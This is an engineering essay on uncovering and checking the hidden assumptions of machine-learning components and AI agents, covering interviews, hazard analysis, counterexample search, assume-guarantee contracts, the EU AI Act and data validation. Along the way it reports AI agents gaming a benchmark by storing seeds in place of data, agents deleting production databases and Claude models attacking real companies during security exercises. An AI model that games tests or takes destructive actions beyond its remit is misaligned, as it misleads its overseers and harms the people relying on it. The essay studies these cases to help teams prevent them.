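Lemkin's and Crane's posts are first-hand, but they come from customers with a grievance. The agents' explanations need particular caution. An agent asked why it deleted a database produces a plausible answer, as Mythos 5 did when researchers questioned it, and Anthropic found that such answers changed with the wording of the question. The permissions and the location of the backups are firmer evidence because an engineer can inspect them. A token that could manage domains but not delete storage would have prevented the PocketOS deletion even if the agent had made the same guess. A check on the deletion request before it ran might also have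 prevented it.

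## How to find the assumptions

An engineer can look for a component's assumptions in four steps: interview the people who work around it, analyse the hazards, search for counterexamples and question the tests. The engineer learns from the interviews what goes into the component and who acts on its output, then analyses each of these flows for hazards. These hazards help the engineer choose conditions for a search program to vary in simulation. Questioning the tests comes last so that it can cover the search results as well as the component's original scores.

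### Interview the people who work around the component

Often someone already knows what a component depends on but has not told the person who needs to know. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, collected such cases for *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*. Between November 2019 and July 2020, they held one-hour interviews with 20 practitioners who had developed or deployed models in live systems. They asked for examples of mismatch, meaning problems that were caused by an incorrect assumption about part of the system and would have been avoided if information had been shared. Two researchers judged each example separately, and a third helped to settle disagreements.

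The interviews produced 140 mismatches. Behind these were 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on, which the researchers sorted into seven categories and 34 subcategories. The categories convert easily into a checklist:

| Category | Share of the missing information | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | What input does it accept, and what does its output mean? Do its test cases include bad input? |
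| Operational environment | 16% | How much computing power is there? What does the live system log, and who sees the logs? |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Who will use the output, for which decision? What counts as success? |
| Raw data | 10% | Who collected it, where and when? What does a blank value mean? |
| Development environment | 9% | Which languages and libraries do the engineers use? What do neighbouring components expect? |
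| Operational data | 8% | Where does the live data come from, in what units and how often? |
| Training data | 6% | Which steps turned the raw data into training data, and does the live system repeat them? |

These shares measure how often a subject came up, not how much it matters. Lewis and colleagues also surveyed 31 practitioners, about half of whom they had interviewed. All 31 rated the format and meaning of live data as important, although the interviews had produced only three examples of a mismatch there. The fever model's dependence on Celsius belongs in this subcategory. Interviewees gave 20 examples involving logs and other measurements from the running system, but survey respondents rated this subcategory "not important" more often than any other in its category. The survey included few operations staff, who would have used those logs, and most interviewees could not name an operations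 person on their team.

An interviewer should go through the checklist separately with the people who build the model, those who integrate it and those who run it. Each group should describe what it receives and what it hands over. For example, some software engineers in the study had received test data from the data scientists that contained no faulty or unfamiliar input.

The sample was small, came from the researchers' own contacts and consisted mostly of data scientists. It also predates agents built on language models. A team using an agent should add questions about what each tool can change and what each credential allows, since the PocketOS deletion depended on a token whose permissions its owner did not know.

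### Why a request for "your assumptions" fails

Practitioners disagree about what an assumption is, so asking them for a list gives patchy results. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning and asked them to analyse passages from the documentation of three language models. Some interviewees thought of assumptions as givens outside the work, such as one developer's example that numbers can model human behaviour. Without that assumption there would be no project, so nobody examines it. Others looked for assumptions inside the work, in the choice of data, model or business goal. These are easier to examine, but people have a reason to defend them because the project already relies on them.

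Asked to name an assumption behind the fever model, a manager might say that a fever score helps nurses, and an engineer might say that no temperature is missing. Both answers are reasonable, but they miss the assumption that temperatures are in Celsius.

The interviewees' routines didn't make up for this. Many looked for assumptions only after a surprise. One technical lead described taking parts of the data for granted until a model did better than expected, and only then checking whether a feature was leaking the answer. A failure with ordinary-looking results would not prompt such a search. When people did record an assumption, they might put it in a change log or a separate section of a document. They usually had no guidance on how much detail to give, and they rarely updated what they wrote. Another technical lead reduced assumptions to short, clear statements and later forgot what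 was behind them. Readers also skip these records. A lead data scientist treated the safety reports that accompany language models as mere "terms and conditions".

Mothilal and colleagues propose recording each assumption together with its target, the conclusion or goal it is meant to support. The writer then looks for assumptions about what the target means, about whether the chosen action is appropriate, and about whether that action will achieve the target. If the target is "nurses see the sickest patients first", the fever model yields three:

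- Meaning: the sickest patients are the ones with a fever.
- Choice of action: scoring the temperature works better than asking a nurse to judge.
- Achieving the target: a nurse who sees a high score will come sooner.

The researchers have not yet tested whether teams that use this format find more assumptions, but the format gives readers something to dispute, unlike a bare statement such as "temperature is sufficient".

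Software can help find assumptions that developers have already mentioned. Yang, Liang and Ma (2024), in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, trained classifiers to recognise them in the discussions and change records of two deep-learning frameworks. The best, a small language model trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.89 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model of the time. The group had earlier found 3,084 assumptions in the code comments of nine frameworks. In one TensorFlow comment, a developer noted the assumption that a weight had only one user, and added that someone should write a check for it.

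Interviews and records miss what nobody knows. The Carnegie Mellon researchers excluded problems that sharing information could not have solved. Anthropic's disappearing-token fault was this kind of problem, because no engineer knew about the hidden bug.

### Analyse the hazards with guide words

Guide words help a team think of failures that nobody has experienced yet. Chemical engineers developed the method, usually called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), to examine plants pipe by pipe. For each flow, they ask what would happen if there were no flow, more flow than intended, a late flow, or the wrong substance. A team can examine data flows in the same way.

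A triage model in an emergency department, for example, might take vital signs from a bedside monitor and score how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The table applies four guide words to one of those signs, blood oxygen level, which a clip on the finger measures with light.

| Guide word | What happens to the reading | Effect on the score | Assumption exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The clip falls off, and the software repeats the last value | A worsening patient looks stable | Every value is a new measurement |
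| More | Carbon monoxide in the blood makes the clip read too high | A poisoned patient looks well | The reading tracks the oxygen in the blood |
| Late | Readings wait ten minutes in a network queue | The score describes the patient's earlier condition | Readings arrive within a minute |
| Other than | The monitor is still registered to the previous patient | The score goes into the wrong record | The monitor and the record belong to the same person |

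All four are silent failures. The same guide words also apply to the component's output. Applying "more" to the requests that Waymo's cars sent to remote staff raises the question of what happens when hundreds arrive at once. For an agent, the flows include the results of its tools. "No" covers an empty database result like the one that preceded the Replit deletion, and "other than" covers a command that reaches production instead of staging. Matching a guide word to an accident is easy afterwards, but a team working beforehand would have had many other rows to consider.

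Guide words describe deviations, but a learned component can also cause harm without any deviation. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives the example of a car that keeps to its lane by measuring the distance to the lane markings. After roadworks, the old markings may still be visible. The component can locate them correctly, measure the distance accurately and still guide the car into the next lane. An analysis that lists only the component's faults would miss this hazard.

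Smith and colleagues therefore recommend examining accurate outputs as well as errors, alongside the usual fault analysis. For the triage model, this means also asking how a correct score could hurt someone. The model might correctly predict that a patient will survive the night because such patients always received immediate treatment in the training data. If staff delay treatment because the score is low, the prediction no longer holds.

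The method depends on the team's diagram and imagination. It cannot reveal a flow that nobody drew, such as interference between two of a car's radars that share a radio band. It also handles combinations badly. Five inputs and four guide words give 20 single deviations but 160 ways for two inputs to deviate at once. Because nobody wrote the model's rules by hand, the team can only guess how the model will respond to most of these deviations.

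### Search for counterexamples

A search program can try those combinations in simulation. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called REAL, which starts from Jackson's relation that domain assumptions and a specification together entail a requirement (D, S ⊨ R). REAL searches for exceptions, which are conditions that the designers would accept as normal use but under which R fails.

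The engineers first write a grammar, a set of rules for combining people, surroundings and behaviour into scenarios. An evolutionary algorithm generates a batch of scenarios from it and runs each one in a simulator. Scenarios that break a requirement score highly, and the algorithm uses them to produce the next batch. If θ stands for one choice of conditions, such as a child crossing from the left in fog, a result counts as a valid failure only when both of these hold:

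D(θ), S ⊭ R  and  Φ(D(θ)) = true

The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail", and Φ is a test of whether the conditions are physically plausible and within the system's intended use. A failure that does not pass Φ is called spurious, but it may still reveal a limit on the operating conditions that the engineers had never written down.

The researchers tried this on a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a fixed braking rule. With weather and clothing held constant, the detector consistently failed to recognise children, who were smaller in the image, with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. It had much less trouble with adults. Moderate fog made the problem worse, and the car braked late for at least one adult in bright clothing. The system depended on an assumption missing from its design, that pedestrians are adult-sized.

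Retraining supported this diagnosis. After the researchers trained the detector on 1,000 more examples of children, collisions in the scenarios that had failed dropped from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Replacing the detector with a larger one improved accuracy, but the car still braked too late at short distances, which the researchers attribute to slower processing. The larger detector was only 1.6 milliseconds slower, and a car at 30 mph travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else probably contributed.

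These are early results from one simplified system. The fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian, and a detector that missed only 55% of children would still miss the child in all five runs about 5% of the time. Bennaceur and colleagues did not compare REAL with another method or involve any actual stakeholders, and they grouped the failures by hand. They acknowledge that the search covers only what the grammar can express. Their experiments had no dogs or falling pedestrians, and a search for the Cruise taxi's assumptions would have found nothing useful unless someone had included in the grammar a person thrown into the taxi's lane by another car.

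The test that decides whether a failure is valid needs as much scrutiny as the search that finds it. Uber's designers could have labelled a pedestrian away from a crossing as outside the intended use, and the search would have discarded the scenario that killed someone in Tempe. Before calling a failure spurious, a team should check whether the conditions that produced it occur where the system runs.

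Some components have no requirement precise enough for a simulator to test. An older version can then serve as the standard. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, examined 30 programs that AI agents had rewritten to score better on benchmarks, for tasks such as assigning language models to processors. Their tool works out from the benchmark's code which inputs are valid, then searches for inputs on which the new program does worse than the human-written original. It found 49 distinct weaknesses:

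- 25 in running time
- 11 in memory use
- 7 in correctness
- 6 in the quality of the solution

One rewritten program checked every processor again for each processor it considered. With ten times as many processors, it would take about 100 times as long, while the original would take ten times as long. The rewrite was adequate only if the cluster stayed about as small as the benchmark's. Comparing a rewritten program with the original cannot expose an assumption they share.

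### Question the tests

Searching harder doesn't help if the test accepts the wrong behaviour. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley describe how their coding agents built a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, the store suddenly became roughly six times faster. It passed every correctness test, even though its behaviour was wrong.

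A human reviewer found the speed suspicious and read the code. The benchmark used a formula to compute each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent had worked this out, so the store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark read it. This would help under one of the paper's specifications, where 250 million values of 100 bytes take up 25 gigabytes, well over the 8-gigabyte memory limit, but the same number of seeds takes up only 4 gigabytes. A customer's data does not follow the benchmark's formula, so the store could not have returned it.

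*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that a store must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a test represents and real conditions, where "model" means a description of the environment, not a learned component. The benchmark's values were predictable, but real values may not be.

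Closing one gap does not close the other. If the team had written the missing requirement but kept the predictable values, the same store would still have passed. Unpredictable values would have defeated that trick, but without the requirement in the specification, a store might have passed using some other shortcut. The team now recommends adding hidden randomness to the values and restarting the store during a test to see whether the data survives.

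Both gaps also appear in the incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies during security exercises. In Krentsel and colleagues' analysis, the model gap was the false belief that the environment was sealed, and the requirement gap was the lack of any instruction requiring the agent to stop and report when the evidence contradicted what it had been told.

Two questions help to find such gaps in any test: what could pass it without doing the job, and what stays constant in the test but varies in use? In another run of the Berkeley system, the keys in the test data were whole numbers with few gaps, and the agent used each number directly as a position in a list. This was very fast, but ordinary text keys would have broken it. Liu and colleagues suggest scrambling the keys to prevent the shortcut. If a customer's keys really will be numbers like these, they recommend writing that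 into the specification, which turns a hidden assumption into a legitimate design choice. The choice of testers matters too. Lorica (2026) points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that trained nurses alone cannot adequately test a medical device that patients will use themselves.

Whether anyone questions the tests still depends partly on luck. The reviewer read the code because a sixfold gain was hard to believe, and a similar trick that gained only 5% might have gone unnoticed. The Berkeley system now includes an agent that regularly inspects the code for such tricks and adds tests against them. But a reviewer, human or AI, who reads only the same incomplete documents can easily miss the same omission.

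### Rank the list, because it never ends

Krentsel and colleagues accept that no one can finish finding the assumptions, at least for systems in an open and changing world. To prove that a description of the environment omits nothing important, an engineer would need a fuller description to compare it with, and the same doubt would apply to that one. A complete list is possible only for a strictly bounded task. For example, an engineer can check all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs to a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, but that check covers only the arithmetic, not whether the circuit overheats.

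A list of assumptions can be useful without being complete, and an engineer can use Jackson's relation to drop much of it quickly. The engineer imagines that an assumption is false and asks whether the requirement would still hold. If it would, as with an assumption about the colour of a thermometer's casing, the assumption doesn't belong on the list.

What remains needs an order. One simple rule is to score each assumption from 1 to 3 for the harm if it fails and from 1 to 3 for how likely it is to change, multiply the two, and start with the highest product. When two products are equal, the assumption that is easier to check goes first. Here are some invented scores for the triage model:

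| Assumption | Harm | Likelihood of change | Product | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor and the record belong to the same person | 3 | 3 | 9 | Medium: scan the patient's wristband |
| Readings arrive within a minute | 3 | 2 | 6 | Easy: compare the time stamps |
| Patients resemble those in the training data | 2 | 3 | 6 | Hard: compare scores with outcomes over months |
| The reading tracks the oxygen in the blood | 3 | 1 | 3 | Hard: take a blood sample |

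Ease of checking breaks ties but is not multiplied into the score, because trivial assumptions are often the easiest to check. If it were, with 3 for easy and 1 for hard, a harmless, stable assumption that is easy to check would score 1 × 1 × 3, the same as the oxygen reading in the last row. Any assumption with a harm score of 3 needs some response, even if it rarely fails and is hard to check. For example, the hospital could tell staff to ignore the triage score for anyone rescued from a fire.

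The harm score should reflect how long a failure could go unnoticed. A fault that gives ten patients a day the wrong score affects ten people if staff notice it the same day, and 900 if they take three months.

Likelihood is the easiest score to get wrong, because people rarely expect something they have always taken for granted to change. Records of past changes are better evidence than a developer's confidence, and the team that controls the upstream software may know what it plans to change next. The scores also go out of date. Cloudflare's assumption that a query would return columns from only one database might have deserved a 1 for years, and then a 3 once engineers scheduled the permissions change.

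## How to write assumptions down as contracts

Most assumptions on a team's list start as ordinary sentences, such as "the reading is in degrees Celsius". Software can check them only after an engineer rewrites them with defined quantities and limits. More exact wording lets software check more, but some assumptions cannot be stated exactly.

### Model documentation and descriptors

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a trained model's intended uses, its accuracy and the groups of people they tested it on. Datasheets do the same for datasets. In one published card, for a network that detects smiles in photographs, the developers recommend uses such as finding photos of smiling people. They rule out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training images judged how a face looked, not how the person felt. Prose suits this assumption because a program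 can't easily tell whether a customer plans to treat a smile as a sign of happiness.

*Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt, 2019) points out that such documents leave out what software engineers and operations staff need to know, and that software can't read them. The researchers, whose project also produced the mismatch interviews, proposed descriptors. These are files with a named field for each attribute of a model, a dataset or another part of the system. For the fever model, the thermometer's descriptor would have a field for its output unit, and the model's descriptor a field for its input unit. A program could compare the two whenever the hospital replaced either part.

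Such a comparison can pass when the parts don't fit. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a system requires an accuracy of at least 90%, and a data scientist has entered 92% in the model's descriptor. The software engineer compares the two figures and accepts the model, then measures 65% on the available test data. The 92% was true only of data like the training data, so the engineer also has to compare the datasets, using a chi-square test:

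χ² = Σ (Xᵢ − N·pᵢ)² / (N·pᵢ)

N is the number of test examples, pᵢ is the share of label i in the training data, and Xᵢ is the number of test examples with that label. A χ² above a chosen threshold counts as a mismatch. Suppose 20% of the training images contain a pedestrian, but 40 of 100 test images do. The expected numbers are 20 with a pedestrian and 80 without, so χ² = 20²/20 + 20²/80 = 25, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. But this test compares only how often each label occurs. χ² would be 0 if 20 of the 100 test images contained a pedestrian, even if all 100 were taken in fog.

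The researchers' first goal for automation was modest. They wanted to write scripts that would detect two or three mismatches in one project.

### Operating conditions and assumptions of use

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier whose developers assume that it will be used only in good light. They might assume this because of the sensor's limits, past uses or the data they trained and tested it on. The guidance treats recording this assumption as crucial because the classifier's safety argument depends on it. In low light, the classifier's output may no longer meet the safety requirements.

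An assumption such as "good light" must be defined before a program can check it. For example, suppose a self-driving car has a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to a human driver if the level drops below a minimum set in the description of its operating environment. Engineers who work on self-driving cars call the full set of such conditions the operational design domain.

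Replacing "good" with a number makes the condition checkable but loses part of its meaning. A car driving into a low sun would pass a brightness check, even though the sun can blind its camera. The handover also depends on the driver being ready to take over, and many drivers in the Autopilot crashes were not. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the key assumptions for as long as the system operates and to reduce the risk if one fails. A developer who follows this guidance would have to examine the handover too.

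The guidance calls for the same precision about output. The initial requirement might be that the detector identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

A supplier has a harder problem when it develops a part before any carmaker has bought it, because the vehicle doesn't exist yet. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier imagines a plausible vehicle, develops the part for it and gives customers a list of "assumptions of use". For example, a camera supplier might list the range of supply voltages and how soon the car's computer must react to an error signal. The carmaker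 then has to check each item against the real vehicle, whereas a model card doesn't require anyone to do such a check. If an item doesn't hold, either the vehicle or the part has to change.

The supplier can list only the assumptions it has noticed. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes incomplete conditions of use as a common reason why work goes back and forth between manufacturers and suppliers. Typical omissions include how often a part fails and how parts might interfere with each other through a shared resource. The radars in Uber's test car could interfere with each other in this way.

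### The assume-guarantee contract

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A stands for the assumptions and G for the guarantees. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, define both as sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one possible combination of values for everything the contract covers. For the fever model, it consists of the patient's true temperature t, the reading x and the score p. A contains every behaviour in which the assumptions hold, and G every behaviour in which the guarantees hold. A component M is the set of behaviours that can occur when it is running. It meets the contract if:

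M ∩ A ⊆ G

Whenever the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold too. Equivalently, each of the component's behaviours is either in G or outside A. This is Jackson's relation written with sets, where A is the domain assumptions, M is the machine and G is the requirement.

Here is a contract that the fever model meets:

- **A:** the reading x is within 0.2 of the true temperature t in degrees Celsius.
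- **G:** the score p is at least 0.5 if t is 38.2 or more, and at most 0.5 if t is 37.8 or less.

When the new thermometers send 98.6 for a healthy patient, the model returns a score of 1 and meets its contract, because A doesn't hold. Under the contract, the fault lies with the thermometer, but the wrong score can still reach a nurse. A program can't check A directly, since it receives x and not t. It can check only a consequence of A, such as whether x lies between 30 and 45, and a worn probe's readings would usually pass that check. Engineers can write contracts for an agent's tool calls in the same form.

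A contract can also be impossible to meet. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if at least one component can meet it, and compatible if at least one environment can satisfy its assumptions. Suppose a ward requires a score of at least 0.5 for every patient at 38.0 or above, and a research team adds that patients below 38.5 must score at most 0.4. No model can satisfy both requirements for a patient at 38.2, so the contract is inconsistent.

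An incompatible contract is easier to miss. One engineer might write that a detector needs exposures of at most 5 milliseconds, to limit blur, and another that it needs at least 10, to limit noise. No camera can deliver both, so no behaviour satisfies the assumptions and A is empty. A detector breaks a contract only when the assumptions hold and the guarantee fails, so every detector meets this one, even one that never detects anything. Meeting the contract is therefore no evidence that the detector works.

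### When one part may replace another

A new component may safely replace an old one if it assumes no more and, under the original assumptions, guarantees no less. If (A, G) is the old contract and (A′, G′) the new one, this means:

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∩ A ⊆ G

The first condition ensures that every environment that suited the old component also suits the new one. The second compares the guarantees only where the old assumptions hold, because the old component promised nothing elsewhere. Incer and colleagues call this relation refinement. Here are three invented detectors:

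| Detector | Light it assumes | Distance at which it guarantees to find pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Old | At least 100 lux | Up to 50 metres |
| New, for day and night | At least 10 lux | Up to 50 metres at 100 lux or more, otherwise up to 30 metres |
| New, long-range | At least 200 lux | Up to 80 metres |

The day-and-night detector can replace the old one, even though its 30-metre guarantee looks weaker, because the old detector guaranteed nothing below 100 lux. The long-range detector cannot replace the old one, because at 150 lux it guarantees nothing, while the old one had to find pedestrians up to 50 metres away. The long-range detector could still score higher on a benchmark of bright images, so a team that upgrades a model should compare assumptions as well as scores.

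The rule doesn't cover behaviour outside the original assumptions. If an engineer changes the fever model to return an error for any reading outside 30 to 45, the new version is a valid replacement. But a program that has always received a number may crash on its first error, as Cloudflare's newer proxy did when it rejected the oversized file.

### A camera and a detector that fail together

Two parts can each meet their own contract and still fail as a pair. Suppose a carmaker buys a camera module from one supplier and a cyclist detector from another:

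| | Camera module | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Light of at least 50 lux | Exposure of at most 10 milliseconds |
| Guarantees | Exposure of at most 20 milliseconds | Reports every cyclist within 20 metres |

The detector's supplier set the limit because a moving object blurs during a long exposure. The blur in pixels is roughly f·v·e/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, v the object's sideways speed, e the exposure time and d the distance. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a cyclist 20 metres away who crosses at 6 metres per second blurs by 3 pixels in 10 milliseconds and 6 pixels in 20 milliseconds.

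In daylight the camera needs an exposure of only a few milliseconds, and the detector works with it. At dusk, in 50 lux, the camera uses the full 20 milliseconds its contract allows, and the detector misses the cyclist. Both parts still meet their contracts, because the detector's contract doesn't cover a 20-millisecond exposure. Both suppliers could test their parts thoroughly against these contracts and find nothing wrong.

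The carmaker can find the problem on paper by checking whether the camera's contract ensures what the detector assumes. With 1 for the camera and 2 for the detector, the condition is:

A₁ ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂

It fails here, because an exposure of at most 20 milliseconds may be longer than 10.

Engineers can also calculate a contract for the pair, known as the composition. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines it as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own. In the method that Incer and colleagues describe, the engineer looks for a condition A* on the outside input, here the light, that fills the gap:

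A* ∩ A₁ ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂

The camera's present guarantee is not enough at any light level, because the supplier does not promise an exposure shorter than 20 milliseconds even in full sun. Suppose the supplier now guarantees that the exposure in milliseconds is at most 1,000 divided by the light in lux. This allows 20 milliseconds at 50 lux, but only 10 at 100 lux. The pair's contract is then to report every cyclist within 20 metres, assuming at least 100 lux. Between 50 and 100 lux, the pair may miss a cyclist within that distance even though each part meets its own contract.

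The researchers built a software tool, Pacti, that automates such calculations. The first kind of contract it supports consists of linear inequalities, so an engineer would have to approximate the camera's curve with straight lines.

The carmaker could now restrict the system to 100 lux or more, buy a camera with a larger lens, or have the detector retrained on blurred images. It could also shorten the exposure by amplifying the camera's signal. But amplification makes the image noisier, and the detector's contract doesn't mention noise, so the detector might fail again even if every written assumption is satisfied.

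The example also simplifies the detector's guarantee, since no trained detector finds every cyclist. A more realistic guarantee, adapted from Hawkins and colleagues, is that the detector identifies people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. One missed cyclist doesn't violate this guarantee, because accuracy is measured over a whole collection of images.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

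The EU AI Act requires some of this exchange of information for high-risk systems. A provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, must supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect that accuracy. They must also include the human oversight measures, the hardware the system needs and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data.

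*Article 26* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, to take measures to follow the instructions. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the deployer must also monitor the system based on the instructions and, if it controls the input data, ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

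Under the amended Article 25 of the EU AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This doesn't apply to free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out such a change.

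None of these duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, which would probably include the fever model, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

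The Act requires instructions that people can understand, but Article 13 doesn't require them to be in a form that software can check. Stating the unit in the manual, as the fever model's manual does, might therefore be enough to comply. The hospital's duty to monitor the system would then be the only protection.

### Incomplete contracts

The instructions must also be "complete", but Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that complete interfaces are harder to develop and enforce than they look. She retells a case from Binns, whose software measures wafers, the silicon discs used to make chips. His component collected some data only to improve its own performance. When the manufacturing process changed, he changed the data, and users complained because they had come to depend on it, though he had never published it. Even fixing a bug could upset users who had compensated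 for it, as with the miscalibrated signal that Sculley and colleagues describe.

A contract might not have prevented this, because Binns could have met every published guarantee and still broken his users' software. Developers run the same risk when they rely on a language model to meet requirements they left out of the prompt.

Some knowledge never reaches the people who write the contract. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring to a central control room. Experienced operators had anticipated problems from smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant, but they lost these signals in the control room. An engineer listing the control room's inputs would have included the instruments, but would probably have included the smell of oil only if someone had watched the operators at work.

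Contracts for learned components are harder to write because the components' guarantees are hard to define. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) compares two requirements. Engineers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", and the paper recommends programming such a function instead of training it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no full specification. A rule that a pedestrian has two arms and two legs and stands upright leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also depends on recognising arms, which are no easier to define than pedestrians.

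Their answer is to specify as much as possible. For example, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, and moving a person sideways in an image shouldn't change the classification. Each rule covers an unlimited number of images, which no training set can do, though neither defines a pedestrian. Engineers can use such rules to check data, guide training and test the finished model. They can also check the model's output on the road, where a "pedestrian" 12 feet tall would indicate a fault.

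Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a specification helps by working out which methods recommended in ISO 26262 would still apply. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. About half of the testing methods apply without a specification, even if engineers can inspect the component's inner workings, compared with 97% with a complete specification, even if they can't. For verification methods such as code inspection, the second figure is only 26%. A partial specification would help less than a complete one, but the researchers did not measure how much less.

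The main argument for partial contracts is that simple mismatches can be expensive. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, and 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Shaw puts the estimated damage at more than $5 billion. In her paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated its last code release in February and had released only data since then. The contract for such a file doesn't have to cover everything about the software that reads it. At Cloudflare, a single rule against duplicate features would have been enough.

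There is less direct evidence that contracts save money. Benveniste and colleagues cite a 2008 industry survey in which 63% of integration and testing tasks in automotive projects ran late, but the survey doesn't show how many of those delays a contract would have prevented. They also report that industrial partners in SPEEDS, a European research project, found that contracts substantially improved their requirements, but these partners were judging a method their own project had developed.

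Shaw argues for "sufficient correctness" rather than complete contracts, with more confidence required as failures become more harmful and people become less likely to notice them in time. By this standard, the fever model needs a stricter contract if it orders treatment automatically than if a nurse reads every score. A plain list of the data they could rely on would have helped Binns's users. Some would probably have used the rest anyway, so it is safest for the owner of such a component to make internal data inaccessible as well as leaving it out of the contract.

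## How to check a predictive model's assumptions while it runs

A written contract helps only if software checks incoming data against it. The simplest check examines a single value and takes almost no time. Others need weeks of data, a second sensor or a person to establish the right answers. A hospital that runs the fever model might want several of these checks, because each misses failures that another would catch.

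| Check | Assumption it can test | A fever-model failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and range | Each value is present, has the right type and is possible | A probe that reads one degree low |
| Comparison with reference data | Recent values, as a group, resemble earlier ones | A mix-up that gives patients each other's temperatures |
| Test for harmful shifts | The model is still about as accurate as before | A fault too rare to change the average |
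| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | This particular input resembles the training data | A wrong reading that looks ordinary |
| Operating conditions and sensor agreement | The system is where it should be, and its instruments agree | Two probes with the same fault |

### Schemas and ranges

A schema lists the fields a component expects, with each field's type, its permitted values and whether it may be blank. The fever model's schema might require one temperature per patient, stored as a number between 30 and 45. This rule would catch Fahrenheit readings, a renamed column and missing readings that a records system fills in with 0. A schema can also forbid duplicate fields, such as those in Cloudflare's feature file.

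In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Breck and colleagues at Google described an early large-scale system of this kind, which hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty was that machine-learning pipelines tend to keep running when their data takes an unexpected form. The system infers loose limits from the training data, such as a rule that an age can't be negative. Engineers can also record what a value stands for, for example that a whole number is a category code. Without that note, software might treat a hospital's item codes 211 and 220045 as quantities and average them.

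Amazon's tool for the same job, described in *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines*, profiles a dataset and suggests rules based on the profile. An engineer still has to review the rules, because some may reflect accidental patterns in the data. If nobody in the sample had a temperature above 40.1, a rule that set 40.1 as the upper limit would reject the records of the sickest patients.

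A newer approach derives the rules from the code that uses the data. In *PrismaDV* (2026), a language model reads this code and lists what it assumes about each column, such as that one column is never blank or that another depends on it. The system turns the list into rules that Deequ or a similar tool can run. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), a demonstration of the same system, evaluates such rules by whether they predict that a batch of data will crash a program or make its output wrong. This works well for ordinary code, where a line that divides by a patient's weight clearly assumes that the weight isn't zero. But it may miss the fever model's dependence on Celsius, because that dependence is in two constants that came from training, and the code that calls the model may mention only a column named "temp".

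Range checks work poorly when wrong values still fall within the accepted range. Suppose the adults in a hospital weigh 75 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 15 kg, and the schema accepts any weight from 30 to 250. If the scales switch to pounds, only about one patient in 200 will exceed the limit. But the average will jump from 75 to 165, so comparing this week's weights with last month's will make the change obvious.

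### Comparing recent data with reference data

A two-sample test makes this comparison precise. It takes a reference sample, such as last month's temperatures, and a recent one, and asks how often two samples from the same source would differ this much by chance. A common version, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between two curves:

D = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

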